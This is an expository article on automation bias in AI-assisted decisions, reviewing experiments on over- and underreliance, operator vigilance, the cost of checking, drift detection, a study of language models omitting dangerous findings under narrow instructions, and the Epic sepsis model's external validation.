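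Kahn and colleagues see this as some evidence that military education and training with AI help, though they say they cannot prove it. But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The cadets still did better after the model allowed for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

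Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The public switched in 12.1% of cases with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, and the cadets in 6.5% and 6.1%, respectively. Cadets responded more to how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when the researchers described it as still undergoing testing.

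### Experience and time pressure

Experience protected people from wrong advice in several of these experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only nine readers, the lack of change among the most experienced may be partly due to the particular people in that group.

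Rosbach and colleagues found the same tendency in pathology. Across four bands of experience, specialists' reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 with each step up, a total of 0.18 from the least to the most experienced. More than half of the participants had over 15 years in the field, but the group still changed 38 right answers to wrong ones.

Knowing the task may matter more than seniority. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. This could explain why experience made no reliable difference in the Ohio State experiment, where nurses judged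 patients remotely from charts. Nurses who usually work at the bedside may not be able to use much of what they have learned there.

Studies have found conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues limited specialists to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The specialists' average reliance on the AI was higher under the time limit (0.54 against 0.48), but they changed right answers to wrong ones 19 times in 280 estimates with the limit and 19 times without it. These mistakes may have been larger under the limit, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth against 19.4 without it, but they varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

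The time limit also did less harm when pathologists had AI. It raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. A department with too few pathologists might therefore gain more from the aid than a well-staffed one, but its staff would have less chance to notice when the aid was wrong. In a normal working day, though, the pressure comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown on each image, and a pathologist can spend five minutes on a difficult one.

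### Turning down good advice

Underreliance can be just as harmful as overreliance. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

In the annotation experiment, only 21% of workers accepted the correct figure shown on screen for a table from the company BlackBerry. To see why it was correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Difficulty can therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

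Physicians using language models may have done something similar. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure whether either happened.

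Kahn and colleagues report a much larger figure from the West Point experiment, but it probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. They report that participants rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of the public's rounds and 44.4% of the cadets'. Only about half of the advice was correct, so this would mean that people turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The researchers defined following advice as switching to match it, so the count probably includes many people who were already right, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. The figures on wrong advice are more useful, because a participant who switched to a wrong recommendation clearly changed a right answer.

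Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. The 577 participants watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then said how much they would pay to use it on a new diagram, for a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The procedure gave them a reason to bid what they thought an attempt was worth.

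A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate shown, and who did not mind the effort of using it, should have bid 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's value, calculated this way, fell by 20, and participants undervalued the best tool the most. They had fair reasons to bid low, because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and might have got them wrong. Ten diagrams are also a small sample, so someone with a settled opinion of AI tools would have reason not to change it much.

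Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This matters because AI systems sometimes fail at things people find simple, and an operator who overlooks where a tool fails will check the wrong cases. However, the experiment only measured whether people would use a tool, so they might still have caught its mistakes.

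### Sensible deference

As with the definitions of overreliance, counting every accepted mistake as bias would blame people who sensibly follow an aid that is usually right.

The thousand cases described earlier show how strong this objection is. The AI was right on 90% of them. It disagreed with the operator on 260 and was right in 180 of those, or 69%, so an operator who can't tell one disagreement from another should always defer to it. More generally, if *a* is the AI's accuracy on yes/no questions, *h* is the person's, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in *a*(1 − *h*) / (*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)) of their disagreements. If the person is right 95% of the time, the same AI is right in only 32% of disagreements, and the person should usually keep their own answer. Experts therefore have less reason to defer, so part of the effect of experience in the experiments could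 be good judgment.

When operators disagree with an aid, they can usually work out which is right, because they have the scan or the table in front of them. Whether a careful check is worth the time depends on the error. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases, and a two-minute check reveals half of its errors, it takes the operator nearly seven hours to catch each error. That is reasonable for a missed cancer but not for a misfiled invoice, so skipping the check is not always careless.

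Counts of right answers that turned wrong are not enough, because researchers also need to know how people respond to good advice. In the thousand cases, the operator switched to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where only the AI was right and 62.5% of those where only the operator was right. Someone who relied only on the AI's record would switch equally often in both. The 12.5-point difference shows that the operator's own reading of the case helped distinguish good advice from bad, though not enough to beat the AI alone.

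Experiments can separate sensible deference from bias more directly if people also read the same cases without advice. When inexperienced readers did this in the aneurysm study, they correctly judged many of the scans normal, but they stopped calling them normal when the AI disagreed. Deferring could still have been sensible if they thought the AI was better than they were, but it meant giving up a judgement they had been able to make. Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings, so their results cannot show how many of the wrong ratings the radiologists would have got right alone.

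Another way to tell whether people rely on an aid sensibly is to change its reliability. A sensible person relies more on a better aid, provided that they can learn how good it is. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how workers handled the next seven. The workers seem not to have learned from the early figures, perhaps because they didn't notice when those figures were wrong. The cadets did respond to what they were told about testing. Their response was reasonable, but it didn't help them, because the researchers had made each adviser right or wrong at random, regardless of its description.

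The anchoring result is open to the same objection. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate. A weight of 0.44 is close to that, so a hospital could not call it a bias on that basis. Better evidence of bias is that specialists still moved towards the AI when its figure was worse than their own. But they moved less in those cases, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. Together the experiments suggest that people defer more than the evidence in front of them justifies, but still take that evidence into account.

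### Staged advice and inflated error rates

Researchers need enough wrong suggestions to measure how people respond to them, so the aids in these experiments are much less accurate than any a hospital would knowingly buy.

| Experiment | Where the advice came from | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Simulated by the researchers | 12 of the last 40 suggestions |
| Tumour cells | A working image-recognition model | Substantial errors on about half of the images |
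| Aircraft | Simulated by the researchers | About half, at random |
| Emissions figures | Simulated by the researchers | 4 of the last 7 figures |
| Language model and physicians | A model's suggestions with errors added | 3 of 6 cases, in the group with faulty advice |

If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, instead of the experiment's 30%, and the radiologists reacted the same way, the inexperienced group would rate about 77% of scans correctly instead of 62%. But their reactions would probably change. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of good suggestions may be less ready for a bad one than a volunteer who has just seen several bad ones in an experiment. The experiments may therefore overstate how often people make mistakes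 and understate how likely they are to accept a given wrong suggestion.

The AI's error rate can also affect which reviewers seem most accurate. Beck and colleagues found that workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, and they conclude that it matters who reviews an AI's output. But sceptics also rejected more right figures, and four of the seven figures that counted in the experiment were wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, that a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong figures and rejects 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% and rejects 25%. In 100 figures with the experiment's mix, the sceptic would make about 32 mistakes and the enthusiast about 34. If only five of the 100 were wrong, the sceptic would make about 35 and the enthusiast about 26. An organisation that picked sceptical reviewers for an accurate system could therefore end up with more errors, although it might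 still prefer them if accepting a wrong figure were far worse than rechecking a right one.

Low stakes are another reason for caution. Nobody's treatment depended on the mammograms, tumour images or emissions figures, and volunteers may check less when mistakes have no consequences. Low motivation did not seem to be the problem among the online workers, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference to accuracy. But the bonus was only 75 pence, and nine in ten workers could not win it.

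Errors in practice are not planned, so evidence from practice avoids these faults but has others. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of machines that interpret electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. When the machines wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians caught most of the errors, whereas even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment correctly read fewer than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions. An irregular rhythm may be easier to check than a breast scan, and clinicians could examine the patient.

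## Watching for what the system does not flag

When a system misses a problem, its screen usually looks the same as when there is no problem. The operator then has to find the problem without a prompt, whereas a wrong suggestion at least gives them something to check. An operator who also misses the problem makes an omission error.

Most operators have other work besides watching the system. A nurse whose ward has a sepsis alert also has patients to treat, and that work comes before checking the charts that the software has not flagged, which are nearly always fine.

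Vigilance also falls with time. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour for a source where little happens. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that attention declines quickly in aviation, health care, industrial safety and security, regardless of a person's expertise or motivation. Sharpe concludes that designers should work around this limit instead of trying to train people to overcome it. Sharpe opposes expecting perfect, continuous vigilance, which does not rule out short or occasional checks.

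Rare problems are easier to miss, even for someone who is looking for them. Suppose a faint shadow on a scan is 20 times as common in patients with a tumour as in patients without one. In a clinic where one patient in ten has a tumour, 69% of patients with the shadow have a tumour. In a screening programme where one in 1,000 has a tumour, 2% of patients with the shadow do. A reader who reports a shadow only when a tumour is more likely than not will report all of these shadows in the clinic and none in the screening programme, so every tumour that shows up this way in screening will go unreported. The operator of a good aid is in much the same position as the screening reader, because very few of the cases the aid does not flag contain problems.

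### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measures how well people catch what an automatic monitor misses. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 adults, describes the method. Participants flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that went wrong.

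Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. For half of the participants, the computer's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 faults (87.5%) or nine (56%) in every block. For the other half, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

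Participants with constant and variable reliability did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block those with constant reliability caught significantly fewer of the faults that the computer missed. Detection under variable reliability rose above 80% after the fourth block, while detection under constant reliability stayed low. The researchers then switched the automatic monitoring off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not match the variable-reliability group.

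Both groups had detected faults equally well when they did all the tasks by hand, so lack of ability does not explain the gap. The gap seems to appear only when people have other work to do at the same time. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave participants only the gauges to watch, the participants detected faults very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the computer's reliability varied.

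Participants whose computer always caught 56% of faults were no better at finding the ones it missed than those whose computer always caught 87.5%, although they had seven to find in each block instead of two. The researchers suggest that people form a view of a system early and keep it unless something changes their mind, so a consistent system discourages checking even when it performs poorly. With 24 people in four groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the level of reliability.

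If better automation does make operators less watchful, the loss can cancel the gain. For example, an operator who catches 80% of the seven faults the weaker computer misses would bring the total caught to 14.6 of the 16. An operator who catches only 30% of the two faults the stronger computer misses would reach the same total.

### Missing events that the aid did not announce

In *Automation*, a report for NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students completed eight short simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press, and the other half had no aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that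 the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion says that students with the aid detected 65% of these events, but the average implies 59%.) The aid still helped overall, as the breakdown of correct responses shows:

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
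|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The last figure in the "wrong" row follows from the others by subtraction. With the aid, students gave 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it failed. The aid failed on 12% of events. If students had reacted the same way to a worse aid with the same mix of failures, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about 20% of events.

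On average, the students believed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they missed events. However, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that telling operators a system's true accuracy may do little if they still regard monitoring as the system's job.

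Adding a second person did not help either. In a further experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a partner, a prompt to verify each instruction or training about omission errors made no significant difference. If each person in a pair had missed 31% of events independently, both would have missed the same event about 10% of the time, and the average would have fallen to about 0.6. The partner also had arithmetic problems to solve, which may explain why adding one made so little difference. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also concluded that automation bias can affect teams.

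Experiencing missed alarms in training may prepare operators better than being told that alarms can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an automatic alarm and diagnosis system. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later made fewer omission errors but followed wrong diagnoses as often as the second. They seem to have learned only that this alarm can stay silent, and the lesson did not carry over to the system's advice.

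### An aid that is wrong and an aid that is gone

Skitka's students did worse when the aid gave wrong advice than when it gave none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015) describes an experiment that tested this difference directly, in which participants diagnosed problems in a simulated industrial process. The aid first worked perfectly for several trials, so that the participants who had it came to depend on it. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and disappeared for another. A control group never had an aid.

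Wrong advice and missing advice both made people slower and less accurate and increased their workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while losing the aid mainly made people take longer to reach a diagnosis. The researchers recommend that an aid should show when it is less confident, which would help only if the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

This does not show that missed alarms are fairly harmless. People who were diagnosing a problem presumably knew that there was one and could see that they had no advice, but a silent alarm gives neither cue. The green light in the Nairobi clinics is closer to wrong advice, because a clinician can reasonably take it to mean that the system has checked the case and found nothing. An aid that greyed out its light when it had no temperature reading would turn some wrong answers into missing ones, which people seem to handle better.

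### The dispute over complacency

Parasuraman and his colleagues called the effect they had measured complacency, and other researchers objected to the word. NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator who uses the word therefore makes a claim about the operator's state of mind and about what the operator had reason to believe. Often the only evidence for either is that the operator missed something, which makes the explanation circular. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's 2000 argument that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for not detecting signals.

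Another objection is that rarely checking a reliable system can be the best policy. In the gauge experiment, a fault lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only about a third of the faults the system missed, even if they recognised every fault they saw. That might be a sensible way to divide attention between three tasks, particularly since the researchers had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. The low detection rate alone therefore cannot show that participants checked the gauges too rarely.

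Judging whether people monitor automation often enough requires a measure of their monitoring that does not depend on what they miss, and a standard for how often they should look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. By this standard, people should have monitored in the same way however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty, although their monitoring changed over time. This supports the claim that they monitored inefficiently, at least for part of the time. That conclusion depends on the penalties the researchers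 chose, and the finding that reliability makes no difference cannot hold everywhere, since nobody would need to watch a system that never failed.

Eye-tracking shows where people look, but they can look at something without noticing it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules (small growths). The researchers had put a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into one scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not report it. Many of them had looked straight at it, so counting their glances would have suggested that they were attentive.

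Habit may weaken detection too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says that in his own research, AI assistance that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance, which later made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. Less frequent checking does not seem enough to explain this, since people should still recognise an obvious error when they look at it. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for the size of the effect.

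"Complacency" is a poor word for an accident report because using it presumes the operator was at fault. But the critics' point about optimal checking does not settle whether real operators check enough, which depends on how much time and effort a check takes and what it prevents.

### What a check is worth

Suppose that checking a case costs $5 in reviewer time, that a check catches 80% of errors and that an undetected error costs $10,000. If the system is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, checking a case prevents an average loss of $8 (0.001 × 0.8 × $10,000). If it is wrong in 1 case in 10,000, checking a case prevents an average loss of only $0.80.

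| Error rate | Average saving per check | Saving minus the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $80.00 | $75.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 in 1,600 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.80 | −$4.20 |

A reviewer who skips the check when the error rate is 1 in 10,000 is therefore making a sound decision, even though they will occasionally let a $10,000 error through. Investigators who see only that error may call the reviewer complacent.

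The 80% figure is also optimistic for someone who checks cases all day. If tiredness reduced it to 40%, a check at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would save only $4 and would no longer be worth making. An organisation that demands more checks after every missed error may therefore make the quality of its checking worse.

The calculation changes when the error rate can rise without anyone noticing. A reviewer who has stopped checking learns of a rise only when the damage comes to light elsewhere. Suppose the rate was 1 in 10,000 last year, but the reviewer thinks there is a 6% chance that a software update has raised it to 1 in 100. The average rate is then about 7 in 10,000, so a check now saves about $5.55 on average, which is more than it costs. A small chance of a large rise in the error rate is therefore enough to justify checking.

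A check can also protect cases other than the one under review. Some errors are isolated, but a fault like the wrong list of drug routes described earlier produces the same error until someone repairs it. If each error a reviewer finds leads to a repair that prevents 20 more, then at a rate of 1 error in 10,000, a check saves an average of $16.80 instead of $0.80. Reviewers who treat errors as isolated will undervalue checking when faults persist.

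Checking a random sample is a cheaper way to keep some information coming in. With 1,000 cases a day, checking a tenth of them costs $500 instead of $5,000. If the error rate rose to 1 in 100, the reviewer would find the first error after a little over a day on average. If it rose only to 1 in 1,000, that would take 12 or 13 days, and the system would make about 12 or 13 errors in that time. Sampling is therefore much better at giving warning of a collapse than of a modest decline.

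These sums treat the organisation as one person with one budget, but the reviewer spends the time while a patient or customer may bear the loss. A reviewer with a daily quota therefore has reason to skip checks that would be worthwhile overall. Spatola similarly argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for officials in public agencies to rely on the system.

### Hazards that nobody asked about

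The effort a check takes also depends on what the system was looking for, and a language model's instructions can narrow that sharply. Shin tested this in June 2026 with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and an immediately dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin asked four models either to report all clinically significant findings or to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

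When asked for everything, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked about the nodule, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 9%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Shin calls this difference the inattentional gap, after the psychology of people who overlook things while concentrating on something else. The gap is the reporting rate under the open instruction minus the rate under the narrow one, counting only cases in which the model reported the danger when asked openly. A model that could not recognise a collapsed lung would therefore not add to the gap.

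A good answer about the nodule did not mean the rest of the response was safe. GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases but, in a separate scoring of the same responses, left out the dangerous finding in 80%. Someone who judged the report only by its answer to the question would usually have been satisfied.

One objection is that the models did what Shin told them. Shin replies that people in the gorilla experiments were also following an instruction, and that this narrowed their attention. The objection is strongest for a third instruction, which told the models to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. All four models then left out every dangerous finding. The objection is weaker for the request for a detailed work-up, which did not forbid mentioning other findings. A radiologist who noticed a collapsed lung while answering that request from a colleague would be expected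 to mention it.

Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. In a smaller test with 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger under a narrow instruction, although only nine of its responses to the work-up request were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, even when the instruction forbade it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that what it learned about one model applies to the model that replaces it.

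The evidence is limited. It comes from one researcher's preprint, the descriptions were artificial, and the two language models that judged whether each response mentioned the danger were among the models Shin tested. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious. An experiment with chest images gave similar results, but it used only 12 images, two of which turned out not to be X-rays.

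When a model's report does not mention a finding, how much that tells the reader depends on the model's instructions. Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has a dangerous second finding. If the instructions lead the model to mention it 8% of the time when it is present, a report that omits it lowers the chance that the patient has it only from 1% to 0.92%. If they lead the model to mention it 96% of the time, the chance falls to 0.04%. The two reports could be word for word the same, so the reader needs to know what the model was asked. That may be hard to find out if the software company wrote the instructions and the screen does not show them.

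The person may also miss what the model leaves out. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their aid did not announce. If a doctor missed dangerous findings at that rate whenever GPT-4o left them out, 37% of dangerous findings would get past both of them, compared with 3% for Skitka's students working without an aid. This only illustrates how their misses can combine, because the rates come from unrelated tasks and the doctor would probably do better than the students.

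Shin also had a second model check the first model's narrow report against each description for critical findings it had left out. The second model found every omitted danger in 24 cases, but it also raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that contained no such danger. At those rates, 1,000 reports, ten of which omitted a danger, would produce ten real alerts and about 124 false ones. The doctor would no longer have to search every scan for problems the system had not flagged, but would have to keep taking alerts seriously when 12 out of 13 were false.

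## Noticing that the system has got worse

An operator who finds an error has to decide whether it is isolated or comes from a lasting fault. If the fault is lasting, the operator should report it, stop using the system or go back to checking everything by hand. One error is not enough to tell, because an aid that is right 90% of the time makes mistakes even when it is working normally. The only sign of a lasting fault may be that mistakes have become more frequent, and few screens show this.

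### Where lasting faults come from

Drift is a change in the data or the system after deployment that lowers the system's accuracy. It often starts outside the software. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, describes three ways the data can shift. The patients can change, as when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly people for younger ones. A disease can become much more common, as in an outbreak. Or doctors can adopt new guidelines on what counts as the disease, so that the same test results mean something different. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* gives more mundane examples from a list of 14 by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, such as a hospital changing its X-ray scanners or moving to a new edition of the diagnostic codes.

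Other causes include faulty inputs, like the temperatures that stopped reaching the model in the example of the feverish child, and software bugs, like the list of drug routes that silenced some alerts and set off others. Tampering can also leave a lasting fault, but an attacker will usually try to hide it.

Silent updates are the hardest for the operator to suspect, because the supplier changes the model but the screen looks the same. Guan and colleagues cite evidence that an update meant to improve one ability can weaken others, and that retraining a model on new cases can make it worse at old ones. They also describe a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have been improvements, and language models can vary between attempts even without an update, so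 the figure is better evidence of instability than of decline.

### The heart-sound experiment

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI gets worse while they are using it. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation.

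The researchers had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice.

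Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block of ten, compared with 90% for the AI. By the last block, participants' accuracy had fallen to 58%. In the last three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The group that answered first serves as the unaided comparison because its accuracy without the AI did not change significantly over the four blocks.

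Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so a participant could be right only by rejecting it. Participants therefore rejected 58% of the bad recommendations, though some of those rejections may have been guesses. Yet only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed.

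Answering before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected the opposite. Scores varied so much within each group that chance could explain the gap, so the result is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help here than that it did harm. Those who answered first did worse after seeing the recommendation than before, which means they changed some right answers to wrong ones.

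Schlicker and colleagues also report that confidence fell faster than trust in the AI, although the overall drops on the five-point scales were nearly identical, from 3.39 to 3.04 for confidence and from 3.40 to 3.03 for trust. Among participants who answered first, confidence in the unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Their unaided answers were no less accurate, so they seem to have responded to the disagreements by doubting themselves. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% encouraged this.

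The blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers cannot rule out that tiredness or another effect of the sequence contributed to the decline. The last block combined useless recommendations with mismatched pictures, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. A fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is also much steeper than most real declines. More than a third of the participants were still students, though experience made no difference to the results. On a ward, faults would often be subtler and staff busier, but doctors can examine the patient and sometimes find out how a case ended. The participants apparently never learned the right answers, which would have greatly limited what they could notice.

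### How many cases it takes

Suppose an aid's error rate was 5% last year and may now be 10%. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each error a clinician learns of doubles the odds that the rate has risen. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If the odds start even, then after 20 cases with two errors, the average for the worse system, they have risen only to about 1.5 to 1.

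If the error rate rises from *p* to *q*, the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of *D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) per case. Statisticians call *D* the divergence between the two rates. For a rise from 5% to 10%, *D* is 0.0207. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 223 cases on average (4.6 divided by 0.0207).

Only cases with a known outcome count towards the sample needed to detect a decline. If a clinician sees ten patients a day and later learns how one of them turned out, collecting 223 outcomes takes 223 days. If 50 clinicians like this pool their data, it takes less than five days.

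| Rise in the error rate | Known outcomes needed | One clinician | 50 clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | 1,223 | 1,223 days | 24 days |
| 5% to 10% | 223 | 223 days | 4.5 days |
| 10% to 40% | 15 | 15 days | Less than a day |

These figures are optimistic for a single clinician, who would have to know the old error rate and count errors for months. They also hold only if the known outcomes are a representative sample. But patients the aid flags get further tests while those it clears go home, so clinicians hear about its false alarms more often than its misses. Some outcomes also take months to emerge, which further delays detection.

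A clinician who forms an opinion before seeing the aid's answer could instead count disagreements, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Suppose the clinician is right in 80% of cases and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. The clinician and the aid will disagree in 23% of cases if the aid's error rate is 5% and in 26% if it is 10%. Telling those two rates apart takes about 1,870 cases, or 187 days at ten a day. That is a little faster than waiting for outcomes, but the clinician would have to record a first answer every time.

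By this calculation, participants in the heart-sound experiment had little chance of noticing the early declines in the AI's accuracy. Someone who is right 80% of the time would need about 61 cases to establish from disagreements alone that the AI's error rate had risen from 10% to 40%, and the two middle blocks contained only 20. In the last block, that person would have disagreed with the AI in eight cases out of ten, so about seven cases would have been enough. The failure to notice is therefore informative only for the last block, and mainly for participants who had formed their own opinions first.

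Real drift can be just as hard to see. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Its developers trained it on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 admissions in the later period, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it had in the earlier period. To notice the change, a doctor would need to remember fairly precisely how the model had performed on the previous hundred patients.

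### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

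The researchers measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), despite raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Of the patients with sepsis it did identify, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so it provided useful new information for about one in every 38 patients it flagged.

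Epic's testing method concealed the weakness. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested that way gets credit for spotting sepsis that a doctor has already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

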